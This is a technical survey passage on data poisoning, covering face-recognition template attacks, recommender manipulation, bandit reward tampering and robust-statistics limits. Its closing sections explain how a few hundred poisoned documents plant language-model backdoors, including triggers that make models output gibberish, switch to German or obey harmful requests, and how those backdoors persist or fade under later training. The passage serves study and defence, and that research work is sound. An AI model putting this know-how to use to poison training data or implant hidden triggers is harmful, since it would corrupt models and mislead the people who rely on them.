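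Lovisotto and colleagues tried this on 1,000 pairs of attackers and victims, using photographs and adding the glasses digitally. They counted an attack as successful once the system accepted at least half of the attacker's images without glasses. The table shows their results for one recognition model, FaceNet, when the attacker knew the model. Each template started with ten genuine images.

| How the system compares a new face | After 1 false sample | After 3 | After 10 |
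|---|---|---|---|
| With the average of the template | 1% | 9% | 77% |
| With an average that favours recent samples | 6% | 55% | 95% |
| With the most similar sample in the template | 40% | 93% | 95% |

The attack worked faster when the system favoured recent samples, as the centroid analysis would suggest. Comparing a face with only the most similar sample was riskier still, because genuine images no longer diluted a false one. Attackers who had to practise on a different model succeeded far less often, in around 15 percent of cases.

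Discarding old samples had an unexpected advantage for the victim. The systems in the main experiments kept all their samples, so the owner could still log in and had little reason to suspect anything. In earlier work by other researchers, the system started with five samples and discarded old ones. It rejected the owner more than 40 percent of the time after five false samples and more than 90 percent after ten. An owner rejected that often would probably register again, which would remove the attacker's samples.

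Lovisotto and colleagues tested a defence that checks whether consecutive updates move the template in similar directions. Genuine updates tend to move it in varied directions, while an attacker's updates keep moving it towards one face. The check detected more than 99 percent of attacks by the second false sample, when the system still accepted fewer than 6 percent of the attacker's own images.

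The check also made mistakes. When it was set so that false alarms and missed attacks were equally common, it misjudged about 6 to 7 percent of updates for most kinds of natural variation and up to 14 percent when people wore glasses or sunglasses. The test presented the poisoned samples one after another, but on a real phone the owner's logins could fall between them, making the poisoned samples' common direction harder to detect.

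### Web pages that change what a visitor sees

An account's owner can also send false observations without knowing it. In *Take This Personally*, Xing, Meng and colleagues built web pages that made a visitor's browser send requests to YouTube or Google in the background, a technique called cross-site request forgery. To the service, the visitor appeared to have watched certain videos or searched for certain words.

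On new YouTube accounts, the attack promoted videos from all 100 channels the researchers tried. They then recruited 22 volunteers with long viewing histories and tried to promote one moderately popular channel to them. Fourteen volunteers saw the channel's videos among the suggestions every time they watched one of three videos they had chosen. Longer histories seemed to offer some protection, but one account with almost 3,500 past views still showed the promoted videos nearly 80 percent of the time.

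The Google experiments, carried out more than a decade ago, show the effect of memory more clearly. At the time, Google adjusted its results both to a user's last few searches and to their longer history. Xing and colleagues attacked each separately:

| Result of the attack | Recent searches | Longer history |
|---|---|---|
| Pages already among the top ten that moved up | 44% | 17% |
| Pages from the second or third screen of results that reached the first | 28% | Less than 1% |

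An attack on the longer history succeeded only if the page kept its new position through 20 unrelated searches. The short-term attack was easier but soon wore off. It also depended less on what the user had done before. On volunteers' real accounts, 97 percent of the successful short-term attacks still worked, compared with 78 percent of the long-term ones. Amazon used even less history for one list of recommendations, which depended only on the customer's latest search.

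Websites that earn money from adverts have a financial reason to manipulate their visitors' advertising profiles, because they can make visitors look interested in products whose advertisers pay more. *Your Online Interests* reports that this could influence up to 74 percent of adverts chosen because a user had visited a particular seller, but only up to 12 percent of those chosen from the user's general interests. It also found that the attack could raise a fraudulent site's revenue by as much as 33 percent on average.

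Limiting how much each account can influence other people's recommendations would not stop these attacks, because the false data come from the victim's own account and affect only the victim. For the same reason, counting accounts would not reveal anything unusual. The service would have to check whether the user really performed the recorded actions.

### Systems that choose what to learn about

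The systems described so far learn from whatever data arrives, whereas a bandit algorithm also chooses what to try next. It repeatedly picks one of several options, such as adverts or routes, and learns from the reward, such as a click or a quick journey. It has to balance using the option that looks best against trying others that might be better.

One common method, UCB (upper confidence bound), gives each option *a* a score and picks the highest:

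$$\hat\mu_a+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}$$

Here *μ̂*<sub>a</sub> is the option's average reward so far, *N*<sub>a</sub> is the number of times the algorithm has tried it, *t* is the number of rounds and *β* controls how much the algorithm explores. The second term is a bonus for options the algorithm has rarely tried.

Jun, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits*, considered an attacker who wants the algorithm to keep choosing one inferior option. Whenever the algorithm tries a different option, the attacker lowers the reward before the algorithm records it. This requires more access than an outsider who can only add observations has.

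Once the better options look worse by a gap *Δ*, the algorithm returns to one of them only when that option's bonus exceeds *Δ*, which happens only while *N*<sub>a</sub> is below roughly *β*² ln *t*/*Δ*². The attacker has to intervene only on those occasions, so the total effort grows with ln *t*, which doubles between a thousand rounds and a million.

In a simulation of ten million rounds, UCB chose the inferior option 156 times without the attack and in all but two rounds with it. Most of the attacker's effort came near the beginning, when the attacker had to push down the averages of the other options. Jun and colleagues also attacked *ε*-greedy, which usually takes the option that looks best but sometimes picks at random, and found that the effort again grew in proportion to log *t*.

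*Near Optimal Adversarial Attacks on Stochastic Bandits and Defenses with Smoothed Responses* (2020) presents a new attack on UCB and proves that no attack can succeed with much less effort over long periods. It also suggests that UCB may be easier to exploit than methods that make some choices at random, such as *ε*-greedy, although its attack applies only to UCB.

Lykouris, Mirrokni and Paes Leme designed a more robust bandit algorithm in 2018, and Gupta, Koren and Talwar improved on it in 2019. Both algorithms limit the damage to an amount that depends on *C*, the total amount by which the attacker changes the rewards. The 2018 design runs several copies of the learner and gives some of them only a small random sample of the rounds. A copy that receives one round in *C* gets only about one unit of false reward, so it can correct copies that receive more.

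If *C* grows only logarithmically, the guaranteed limit on damage stays small compared with the number of rounds. However, the guarantees assume that the attacker decides how to change the rewards before seeing which option the algorithm picks. The attacker in Jun and colleagues' work sees the algorithm's choice first, so the guarantees do not directly cover that attack.

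## How far one source can move a learned result

Suppose 99 honest phones each report 50 km/h once, while the attacker's phone reports 5 km/h a hundred times. The map service receives 199 reports, slightly more than half of them false. It can take the mean or the median (the middle value when sorted) of either all the reports or one value per phone.

| | All reports | One value per phone |
|---|---|---|
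| Mean | 27.4 km/h | 49.55 km/h |
| Median | 5 km/h | 50 km/h |

The median over all the reports does worse than the mean, although it is known for resisting bad data. There are 100 false reports and 99 honest ones, so the middle report is false. If the attacker had sent 98 false reports, the median would still be 50.

Counting phones instead of reports matters much more here than the choice of formula. With one value per phone, even an ordinary mean is off by less than half a kilometre per hour.

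### Influence and breakdown

The influence of an observation is the change it makes to an estimate. If *n* reports have the mean *x̄*, one more report *x* moves the mean by

$$\frac{x-\bar x}{n+1}$$

which has no upper limit, because *x* can be as extreme as the attacker likes. Adding one report to a median moves it no further than the next value in the sorted list. A trimmed mean removes a fixed share of the lowest and highest values and averages the rest, so an extreme value usually drops out.

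Another option is to keep every value but limit how hard it can pull. Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, describes an estimator by the statistician Peter Huber that does this. The estimate *θ* is the value at which all the pulls balance:

$$\sum_i \psi(x_i-\theta)=0$$

Here *ψ* equals the distance *x*<sub>i</sub> − *θ* up to a limit and stays at that limit beyond it. With a limit of 10 km/h, the estimate for the road is 49.9 km/h if each phone counts once, but 14.9 km/h if each report counts once.

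Statisticians developed these methods to deal with mistakes, not attackers. Hampel collected examples from industry, medicine and seismology and concluded that 5 to 10 percent wrong values were "the rule rather than the exception". Protecting against them reduces accuracy only slightly. When 10 percent of the values come from a distribution three times as wide as the rest, the mean is only about 70 percent efficient, so it needs roughly 1.4 times as much data as the best method. A mean with 6 percent trimmed stays above about 95 percent efficiency, with or without such errors.

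To analyse an attack, researchers need a model of how false data mix with honest data. Chaudhuri, Li and Courtade (2025), in *Robust Estimation Under Heterogeneous Corruption Rates*, describe the classic one, Huber's contamination model:

$$F_{\text{observed}}=(1-\alpha)\,F_{\text{honest}}+\alpha\,F_{\text{false}}$$

Each observation is honest with probability 1 − *α* and otherwise comes from any distribution the attacker chooses, so *α* is the poisoned share of observations. In models with a stronger attacker, the attacker sees the honest data before choosing the false data. Some models also let the attacker replace honest observations, which an outsider who can only add data can't do.

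The breakdown point is the smallest poisoned share that can push an estimate arbitrarily far from the truth. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the idea to Hampel's work of 1968 and 1971. With one value from each of a hundred phones, a single phone can break the mean. Breaking a mean with 10 percent trimmed from each end takes 11 phones, and breaking the median takes 50. (Speeds have natural limits, so on the road an estimate "breaks" once the attacker can set it to almost anything the service accepts.)

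No method can withstand false reports from half of its sources. If 50 phones report speeds near 50 km/h and another 50 report the same speeds plus 1,000, either group could be the honest one. The service receives the same data in both cases, so whatever figure it displays will be at least 500 km/h wrong in one of them. The MIT course notes *Robustness, breakdown points, and 1-dimensional location M-estimators* (2003) prove a general version for any estimate that shifts by the same amount as the data when every value shifts equally.

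Below the breakdown point, an attacker can still do some damage. Suppose that honest speeds follow a bell curve around 50 km/h with a standard deviation of 8 km/h, and that all the attacker's phones report 5 km/h. Out of a hundred phones in total, the estimates are approximately:

| Attacker's phones | Mean | Mean with 10% trimmed from each end | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49.6 | 49.9 | 49.9 |
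| 10 | 45.5 | 48.3 | 48.9 |
| 30 | 36.5 | 37.2 | 45.5 |
| 49 | 28.0 | 26.7 | 33.5 |

The trimmed mean works well until the attacker has more phones than it removes, after which it is hardly better than the plain mean. False low values shift the median towards the slower honest drivers, by an amount that depends on how much honest drivers' speeds differ.

Protection is harder when a system estimates many quantities together. *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness* (Donoho and Gasko, 1992) studies versions of the median for *d* quantities that give the same answer in any coordinate system. One of them has a breakdown point of at least 1/(*d* + 1), and as much as one third if the data are symmetric. Several methods that reject apparent outliers and average the rest have breakdown points of at most 1/(*d* + 1), which is 10 percent for nine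 quantities. Taking a separate median for each quantity keeps the breakdown point at one half, but Chaudhuri and colleagues note that such methods lose accuracy as *d* grows.

### The limit for pooled data

A classifier such as a spam filter learns a rule, and its error is the share of honest inputs that it gets wrong. A classic result from 1993 by Kearns and Li, in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors*, limits how low that error can go. If an attacker controls a share *α* of a single pooled dataset, no learner can guarantee an error below

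$$\frac{\alpha}{1-\alpha}$$

however much data it has and however long it computes. For *α* = 10 percent, the limit is about 11 percent. Kearns and Li state it the other way round: a learner that needs 90 percent accuracy can tolerate only about 10 percent false data.

The proof constructs two situations that the learner cannot tell apart. A simplified version uses 1,000 emails, of which 100 come from the attacker. The other 900 are honest and include 100 copies of a shop's newsletter. If the recipients want the newsletter, the honest copies are labelled "not spam" and the attacker adds 100 copies labelled "spam". If they do not want it, the labels are reversed. In both situations, the filter receives 100 copies with each label. Whichever label it assigns to the newsletter, it will misclassify 100 of every 900 honest emails, or 11 percent, in one of the two situations. The error rate would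 be the same with ten million emails in the same proportions.

The argument requires an attacker who can choose labels, as spammers did when they reported spam to Gmail as "not spam", and who concentrates on one kind of email. Random mistakes are much less harmful because they spread over all kinds of email. Kearns and Li cite earlier work by Angluin and Laird in which learners for some types of rule could cope with any share of random wrong labels below one half.

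The fraction *α*/(1 − *α*) is the number of false observations per honest one. In Kloft and Laskov's analysis of slow attacks, it also limits how far an attacker can move the learned result.

*Robust Learning with Optimal Error* (Blanc, 2026) shows that the limit applies only to rules that always give the same answer to the same input. A filter that randomly marked the newsletter as spam half the time would misjudge only 5.6 percent of honest mail in either situation. Blanc proved that learners can get arbitrarily close to half the old limit with a reasonable amount of data, and earlier researchers had shown that they can't go lower. The old limit is therefore an exception to Kearns and Li's remark that their results also held for randomised rules.

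An attacker who can inspect the honest data and choose which observations to replace does more damage. The best guaranteed error is then 2*α* for a fixed rule and 1.5*α* for a randomised one. It falls to *α* if the learner also has a trustworthy sample of unlabelled inputs, such as unclassified emails known to come from honest senders. Blanc left open whether an efficient algorithm can achieve an error of *α*, and *Efficient Robust Learning at the Information-Theoretic Limit* (2026) takes up the question.

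All these limits are proportional to *α* when it is small, and none of them shrinks as more data arrive.

### Why a false batch has to look honest

If the learner knows which observations came from which source, additional data can reduce the damage. Jain and Orlitsky (2019), in *Optimal Robust Learning of Discrete Distributions from Batches*, give an example. Three sources each supply a large batch of data, and one batch is false. The learner makes an estimate from each batch and averages the two closest estimates. If the false batch produced one of those two, its estimate must be close to an honest one, so it can't distort the average much. If the learner had pooled the data, one third of its observations would have been false and it couldn't have told which.

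Qiao and Valiant (2017), in *Learning Discrete Distributions from Untrusted Batches*, worked out how much this helps when there are many sources. Their example is a phone keyboard that learns which word people mean by a particular misspelling. Nobody makes the mistake often enough for the keyboard to learn from one person, and some people may send false data as a publicity stunt. If each source supplies *k* observations and a share *ε* of the sources is false, the best achievable error is of order

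$$\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k}}$$

once there are enough sources. The error here is the sum of the differences between the estimated and true probabilities of all the possible outcomes.

The square root comes from ordinary random variation. Suppose the map service wants to know how often trips on a road run into a delay, and the true figure is 30 percent. Even honest phones will not all record exactly 30 percent. Over *k* trips, their individual figures have a standard deviation of

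$$\sqrt{\frac{0.3\times 0.7}{k}}$$

A false phone that stays within about three standard deviations is hard to tell from an unlucky honest one. If 10 percent of the phones are false and report as many delays as they can without standing out, they have the following effect on the average:

| Trips per phone | Standard deviation between honest phones | Highest inconspicuous figure | Shift in the average |
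|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 46 points | 100% | 7 points |
| 100 | 4.6 points | 44% | 1.4 points |
| 10,000 | 0.46 points | 31% | 0.14 points |

With one trip per phone, every report is either "delayed" or "not delayed". Both are normal, so the service has no reason to suspect any particular phone. Chen, Li and Moitra (2019) point out in *Efficiently Learning Structured Distributions from Untrusted Batches* that an error of order *ε* is unavoidable in this case. The longer each phone's record, the more closely a false one has to match the truth to avoid suspicion.

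Qiao and Valiant also proved that no algorithm can do substantially better, even with unlimited sources. Batches generated by two different true rates become easier to tell apart as *k* grows, roughly in proportion to √*k*. An attacker who controls a share *ε* of the batches can hide a difference of up to about *ε* between the two collections of batches, which corresponds to a difference of about *ε*/√*k* between the rates.

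Their main algorithm was impractical because its running time grew exponentially with the number of possible outcomes and its guarantee required fewer than one false source in 900. Jain and Orlitsky found a fast method with almost the same dependence on *ε* and *k*. For each set of outcomes, it compares every batch with the median batch and gives a high score to those too far from it. It then deletes high-scoring batches at random until the total score is low enough. Each batch it deletes has at least a 95 percent chance of being false.

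The guarantee covers up to 40 percent false batches, but it includes a constant factor of 100. With 10 percent false batches, the guaranteed error is therefore below the limit for pooled data only if each source supplies more than about 23,000 observations. The method did much better in simulations, where it was nearly as accurate as one given the identities of the false batches, even when the attacker controlled 49 percent of all batches.

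Grouping by source therefore protects the estimate in two ways. It stops a phone from gaining weight by sending more reports, which protected the estimate in the hundred-phone example. It also exposes phones whose records differ from the others, but only if honest phones have supplied enough data to show what a normal record looks like, and in that example each honest phone had sent only one report.

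### Learning rules from many sources

The batch results concern probabilities, such as the chance of a delay. *On the Sample Complexity of Adversarial Multi-Source PAC Learning* (Konstantinov, Frantar and colleagues, 2020) extends the idea to classifiers and many other kinds of learned rule. It proves that a learner can get arbitrarily close to the best available rule if fewer than half of the sources are corrupt and each source supplies enough data. If the data are pooled, an attacker who controls any fixed share of them can prevent this.

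Their learner starts by comparing the sources with each other. For two sources *i* and *j*, it looks for the rule *h* whose measured error differs most between them:

$$d(i,j)=\max_{h}\,\big|\text{error}_i(h)-\text{error}_j(h)\big|$$

If this distance between two sources is small, training on one has nearly the same effect as training on the other. The learner accepts a source if it is close to at least half of the others, then trains on all the data from accepted sources. Since fewer than half of the sources are corrupt, every accepted source must be close to at least one honest source. A corrupt source can pass this test only if its data do little harm.

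The learner does not need to know how many sources are corrupt. However, the proof does not cover computing time, and finding the rule with the largest difference may be very slow for a complex model.

For *N* sources with *k* observations each and a corrupt share *ε*, the learner's error exceeds that of the best rule by roughly

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{(1-\varepsilon)Nk}}+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k}}$$

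in many common settings, leaving out constants and logarithms. The first term is the usual error from having a limited amount of honest data. The second is the cost of the attack, and it has the same form as Qiao and Valiant's result. Increasing the number of phones from 100 to 10,000 makes the first term ten times smaller and leaves the second unchanged. Collecting a hundred times as much data from each phone makes both terms ten times smaller.

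Konstantinov and colleagues also proved that the second term can't disappear. However many sources there are, some attacks have at least a 1 in 20 chance of causing an error above *ε*/(8*k*). This minimum is low, only about 0.01 percent when 10 percent of sources are corrupt (*ε* = 0.1) and every source provides 100 observations (*k* = 100). For classifiers, the true size of the term lies somewhere between *ε*/*k* and *ε*/√*k*.

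Another theorem concerns the common practice of merging all the data before training. An attacker who controls only some of the sources then has at least a 1 in 20 chance of causing an error above

$$\frac{\varepsilon}{8(1-\varepsilon)}$$

regardless of how much data each source supplies. A robust training method applied after the merge does not remove this limit. The attacker is no stronger than before, but the learner has thrown away the information about which observations belong together.

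Sharing data can still benefit honest participants, such as hospitals training a diagnostic model together, when some of the others are malicious. If few sources are corrupt, the combined error is much smaller than the 1/√*k* error each participant could expect from its own data.

### When honest sources differ

These guarantees assume that honest sources draw their data from the same or nearly the same distribution. In practice, phones belong to commuters, delivery drivers and bus passengers, who use a road at different times and in different lanes.

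Qiao and Valiant allowed for small differences. If every honest source is within a distance *η* of the distribution the learner is looking for, the best achievable error is of order

$$\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{\sqrt{k}}$$

Longer records reduce only the second term. The first remains because all the honest sources might differ from the target in the same direction, and no algorithm could detect that from their data.

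The service can do somewhat better if it only needs the average of the honest phones. Suppose their true delay rates have a standard deviation of 5 points. By the same reasoning as in the table, false phones making up 10 percent of the total could move the average by about 1.5 points without standing out. Collecting 10,000 trips from each phone would no longer reduce this to 0.14 points, because the false phones' rates could still pass for real differences between drivers.

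A filter that trusts only sources resembling half of the others could also exclude a group of honest users whose data are unusual, such as people who write their email in a less common language. In other cases, limiting the influence of unusual groups can be useful. Chen and colleagues describe a company that estimates demand from many groups of customers and does not want any small fraction of the groups to distort the result. Whether to treat an unusual group as noise depends on what the system is for.

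The known results are less encouraging when sources differ more. Konstantinov and colleagues cite Qiao (2018), who found that when sources have different inputs but agree on the correct labels, a learner can find a reliable rule for each source but not a single rule that is reliable for all of them. They also cite Mahloujifar and colleagues (2019), who found that when sources have different distributions, an attacker can make any chosen fault in the learned rule more likely, by an amount at least proportional to the share of sources the attacker controls.

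Sources can also differ in how trustworthy they are. Chaudhuri and colleagues studied the case in which the learner knows roughly how likely each observation is to be false. For averages of values within a fixed range, they proved that a simple strategy is close to optimal. The learner picks a threshold *t*, discards every observation more likely than that to be false, and averages the rest. The best threshold minimises

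$$\frac{1}{N(t)}+t^2$$

where *N*(*t*) is the number of observations it keeps. Suppose a service has 100 reports from verified accounts, each with a 1 percent chance of being false, and 10,000 anonymous reports with a 20 percent chance. Using only the verified reports gives a value of about 0.010, while using all of them gives 0.040, so the service should ignore the anonymous reports. If it had only ten verified reports, their value would be 0.10 and it would do better to use everything.

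Chaudhuri and colleagues suggest estimating these chances from past performance. That is less safe against an attacker who behaves well at first, like the Waze bots that had built up a reputation. Their model also assumes that each observation is false independently of the others, but an attacker who controls several accounts may make all their observations false at once.

### When one person controls many sources

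All the results about sources take the number of sources as given. "Fewer than half" means fewer than half of the identities visible to the system, and one person may run many of them. If an attacker adds 100 false phones to the 99 honest ones and each false phone reports 5 km/h once, the median over phones is 5 km/h. One phone produced the same figure by sending a hundred reports when the service counted reports rather than phones.

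## How many poisoned documents a language model needs

The limits in the previous section depend on the attacker's share of the observations or sources. If language models followed the same rule, larger ones would be harder to poison, because they train on more text and an attacker would have to write more to keep the same share.

In early experiments, researchers assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the training text. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Yiming Zhang and colleagues (2024) assumed the attacker controlled 0.1 percent of the text used in pretraining. In this first stage of training, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a huge collection of documents. That share was enough to plant backdoors, but in a collection of 260 billion tokens it comes to about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each. Zhang and colleagues also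 trained all their models, whatever their size, on the same amount of text, so their results could not show whether the attack's success depended on the share or the number of poisoned documents.

### 250 documents at every size

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) pretrained models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They gave each model about 20 tokens of text per parameter, a common estimate of the most efficient ratio, and included 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents. Larger models trained on far more clean text, so the same number of poisoned documents made up a smaller share of their training data. The researchers also trained the two smallest models on half and twice the usual amount of text. They ran each of the 24 combinations of model size, amount of text and number of poisoned documents three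 times with different random seeds, for a total of 72 runs.

The backdoor made the model write gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and several hundred random tokens. The researchers scattered these documents at random through the training data.

They measured gibberish by its perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict:

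$$\text{perplexity}=\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\ln p(x_t\mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right)$$

Here *T* is the number of tokens and *p* is the probability of each token given the ones before it. A perplexity of 20 means predicting a token was, on average, as hard as choosing between 20 equally likely options. Each model continued 300 pieces of unfamiliar text, once with the trigger and once without. The researchers counted the attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity by more than 50, which meant the text had clearly deteriorated.

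The table shows results for 250 poisoned documents, which contained about 420,000 tokens in total. The perplexity figures are approximate readings from charts published by Anthropic, an AI company that took part in the research.

| Parameters | Training tokens | Poisoned share of tokens | Average distance between poisoned documents | Rise in perplexity late in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 12 billion | 0.0035% | 48 million tokens | 240 |
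| 2 billion | 40 billion | 0.001% | 160 million tokens | 410–520 |
| 7 billion | 140 billion | 0.0003% | 560 million tokens | 400–500 |
| 13 billion | 260 billion | 0.00016% | 1 billion tokens | 400–500 |

The attack succeeded at every size, although the poisoned share was more than 20 times smaller for the largest model than for the smallest. With 500 documents, the rise was between 355 and 460 for all four models. With 100 documents, the attack failed at every size.

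The number needed varied somewhat with model size. Perplexity began to climb after about 100 to 125 poisoned documents in the 7 and 13 billion parameter models, and after roughly 150 to 250 in the smallest model.

A comparison between model sizes also changes the amount of clean text. More clean text might dilute the poison, but a larger model learns more from each example, and the two effects could cancel out. The runs with half and twice the usual text keep the model's size fixed. In the 600 million parameter model, perplexity began to rise after about the same number of poisoned documents with all three amounts of text. This is better evidence that dilution matters little, though it covers only a fourfold range of clean data.

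### Switching languages and obeying harmful requests

Souly and colleagues repeated the test with a backdoor that made a model switch from English to German. To save computing time, they continued training a half-trained version of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, on mixtures in which 0.1 to 5 percent of the examples were poisoned. Again, the success rate depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had been trained on. The model rarely switched to German after a phrase that only resembled the trigger.

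The arrangement of the poisoned examples made some difference. A model processes its training data in batches and updates its parameters after each one. When poisoned examples made up a larger fraction of a batch, the model needed more of them in total to learn the backdoor. Souly and colleagues suggest that the model needs a certain number of successive updates on poisoned examples, and ten in one batch contribute to only one update. Documents scattered across a huge collection would rarely share a batch, so this would not hinder a realistic attack.

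The researchers also studied fine-tuning, the later and much shorter stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to obey harmful requests that contained a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples had little effect on the number of poisoned examples needed. They fitted a curve to the results and estimated that a success rate of 80 percent takes about 30 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 34 in one of 100,000, but they warn that other curves could also fit the results.

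Training settings mattered more than the amount of clean data. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to switch languages, they needed between 50 and 90 poisoned examples to exceed 80 percent success, whether the dataset had 1,000 or 100,000 examples. With 1,000 examples, the number needed varied from 20 to 90 depending on the learning rate, which controls the size of each update. The figure of 250 documents therefore applies to one backdoor and one way of training, and other attacks could need more or fewer.

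### Clean training weakens a backdoor

When Souly and colleagues continued pretraining on clean text alone, the language-switching backdoor slowly became less reliable. How quickly it weakened depended on how they had mixed the poisoned examples into the earlier training, although every mixture had initially given a success rate of almost 100 percent. They had too few cases to explain the difference.

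In the Llama experiments, clean fine-tuning after the poisoned examples eventually reduced the success rate to almost zero. Training against the backdoor's specific behaviour worked faster. With GPT-3.5 Turbo, 50 to 100 German questions answered in English substantially weakened the backdoor, and similar training almost eliminated it from Pythia. A developer who didn't know what the backdoor did would find it harder to choose such examples, although ordinary safety training already covers many harmful requests.

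Further clean training can also help the attacker. Heavy poisoning had made Pythia respond to some phrases that only resembled the trigger, which might have exposed the backdoor. Clean training quickly removed these mistakes but weakened the response to the real trigger only slowly.

### Why the number can matter more than the share

In the SpamBayes calculation, an invented word kept its score no matter how much mail the filter trained on, because no legitimate email contained it. Similarly, an attacker who invents a trigger controls every document that contains it, even though those documents are a tiny share of the total.

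Suppose instead that the trigger were more common and appeared in one clean document in a million. If clean documents are as long as the poisoned ones, the largest model's collection holds about 155 million of them, so the trigger appears in about 155 clean documents and 250 poisoned ones. A learner that only counted how often gibberish followed the trigger would estimate a 62 percent chance of it. In a collection a hundred times larger, with the same 250 poisoned documents, the trigger would appear in about 15,500 clean ones and the estimate would fall to 1.6 percent.

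With 100 poisoned documents, the models did not learn the backdoor, even though the attacker controlled every use of the trigger. Each poisoned document shifts the parameters slightly towards the attacker's response, and the model's output changes only after enough of these shifts. Clean documents without the trigger shift the parameters only weakly in the other direction, because some of the same parameters also serve other purposes. This would explain why backdoors fade slowly under clean training.

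If so, the backdoor also fades somewhat between one poisoned document and the next. In the training data of the 13 billion parameter model, the poisoned documents were about a billion tokens apart on average, and the attack still worked. In a collection of ten trillion tokens, 250 poisoned documents would be 40 billion tokens apart on average. The experiments by Souly and colleagues do not show whether a backdoor could still build up over such distances.

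### General quality depends on the share

An attacker who wants to make a model worse at everything has to compete with all the clean text. Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-Training Data Poisoning*, measured how much a poisoned share *ε* of the training tokens raised a model's perplexity on clean text. They compared each poisoned model with a clean one of the same design, trained for the same time. The relative increase roughly followed a power law:

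$$\Delta(\varepsilon)=\frac{\text{perplexity}_{\text{poisoned}}}{\text{perplexity}_{\text{clean}}}-1\approx C\,\varepsilon^{a}$$

The exponent *a* was not a whole number, and both *a* and *C* changed with the model's size and the length of training. Halder and colleagues found this surprising because a simple argument predicts an exponent of 2.

The example of the hundred-phone road shows why. One phone that reported zero shifted the average by 0.5 km/h, a squared error of 0.25. A second such phone doubles the error to 1 km/h but quadruples the squared error to 1.

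The same reasoning applies to any model whose training error changes smoothly around a well-defined minimum. In a version with only one parameter, let *θ*<sub>0</sub> be its best value on clean data, *h* the curvature of the clean error at that point, and *g* the slope of the error on poisoned data there. Poisoning moves the parameter by an amount proportional to *ε*. Since the clean error is flat at its minimum, the damage grows with the square of that movement:

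$$\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0\approx-\varepsilon\,\frac{g}{h},\qquad \text{added error}\approx\frac{h}{2}\,(\theta_\varepsilon-\theta_0)^2=\frac{g^2}{2h}\,\varepsilon^2$$

Halder and colleagues proved that under these conditions only whole-number powers of *ε* can appear, so a fractional exponent means that at least one of the conditions does not hold.

They found one way this can happen. Suppose that rare, extreme examples carry useful information, and that the learner cuts off every value above some limit *τ*. A low limit discards useful information and causes an error of about *τ*<sup>−β</sup>. A high limit preserves that information but gives the poison an influence of about *ετ*<sup>γ</sup>. The exponents *β* and *γ* depend on the data and the attack. The best limit balances the two errors and therefore changes with *ε*, which leads to

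$$\Delta(\varepsilon)\propto\varepsilon^{\,2\beta/(\beta+\gamma)}$$

If *β* and *γ* are both 1, for example, the damage is proportional to the poisoned share itself instead of its square.

A language model has no explicit limit of this kind, but Halder and colleagues suggest that the length of training plays the same role. Longer training captures more of the features of clean text that are very slow to learn, but it also gives the poison more influence over parameters that clean data barely constrain. This is still a hypothesis, and it assumes that real training stops near the point where the two effects balance.

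In their simplified model, the exponent can also depend on the amount of clean data per parameter. In one example, cutting the poisoned share to a quarter cuts the damage to a quarter if clean data are plentiful, but only to a half if they are scarce. When they are scarce, a single poisoned example can outweigh the few clean ones that affect the same parameter. A rare trigger resembles an extreme case of this scarcity, with no clean examples.

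The damage to a model's general quality shrinks along with the poisoned share of its training data. A fixed 250 documents should therefore do less of this damage as the collection grows, even if they can still plant a backdoor.

### False claims that compete with true ones

A false medical claim lies between these two cases because its subject is narrow, but honest documents discuss the same subject and may contradict it. Alber and colleagues tested such claims in a 2025 study in *Nature Medicine*. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* reports that harmful completions rose by 4.8 percent when medical misinformation made up 0.001 percent of a model's training data. The model's scores on standard language tests did not change, so those tests would not have revealed the attack.

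This share is about six times larger than the 250 documents' share of the 13 billion parameter model's training data, yet the effect was much weaker than a working backdoor. Competition from true text could plausibly explain the difference, but the studies measured different things. It is also unclear from this single result whether the number or the share of false documents mattered.

Alber and colleagues also checked the model's answers against a database of established medical relationships. The check caught 91.9 percent of the harmful answers, but about one in five of the answers it flagged were harmless.

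Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026) provide a better comparison of number and share in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*. They trained models of 65 million to 1.3 billion parameters on text that included praise for one company over a rival, such as Citroën over Renault. They measured how often each model assigned a higher probability to a statement favouring the promoted company than to the same statement with the names swapped. Clean models did so slightly more than half the time.

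Graf and colleagues set the poisoned share in advance, but they used about 40 training tokens per parameter, so the number of poisoned tokens can be calculated. The table pairs models trained on similar numbers of poisoned tokens that made up very different shares of the training data.

| Parameters | Poisoned share of tokens | Poisoned tokens | Shift towards the promoted company |
|---|---|---|---|
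| 65 million | 0.01% | 260,000 | 9.5 points |
| 709 million | 0.001% | 284,000 | 11.1 points |
| 150 million | 0.01% | 600,000 | 16.0 points |
| 1.3 billion | 0.001% | 520,000 | 11.2 points |

In the first pair, a tenfold difference in share hardly mattered. The second pair's result is less clear, and the researchers did not design the experiment for this comparison. But the result suggests that the number of poisoned documents can matter more than their share for some ordinary claims too, perhaps because few honest pages compare the same two companies so directly.

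Most of the shift disappeared after clean instruction training, especially in larger models. At the highest share, 0.1 percent, the shift fell from 18.6 to 7.4 points in the smallest model and from 19.0 to 2.6 in the largest.

### Backdoors that survive later training

Developers normally put a pretrained model through several further stages before releasing it. Souly and colleagues did not test whether their gibberish backdoor would survive realistic versions of these stages. In the earlier work by Yiming Zhang and colleagues, a gibberish backdoor survived such stages, but backdoors that made models obey harmful requests mostly did not.

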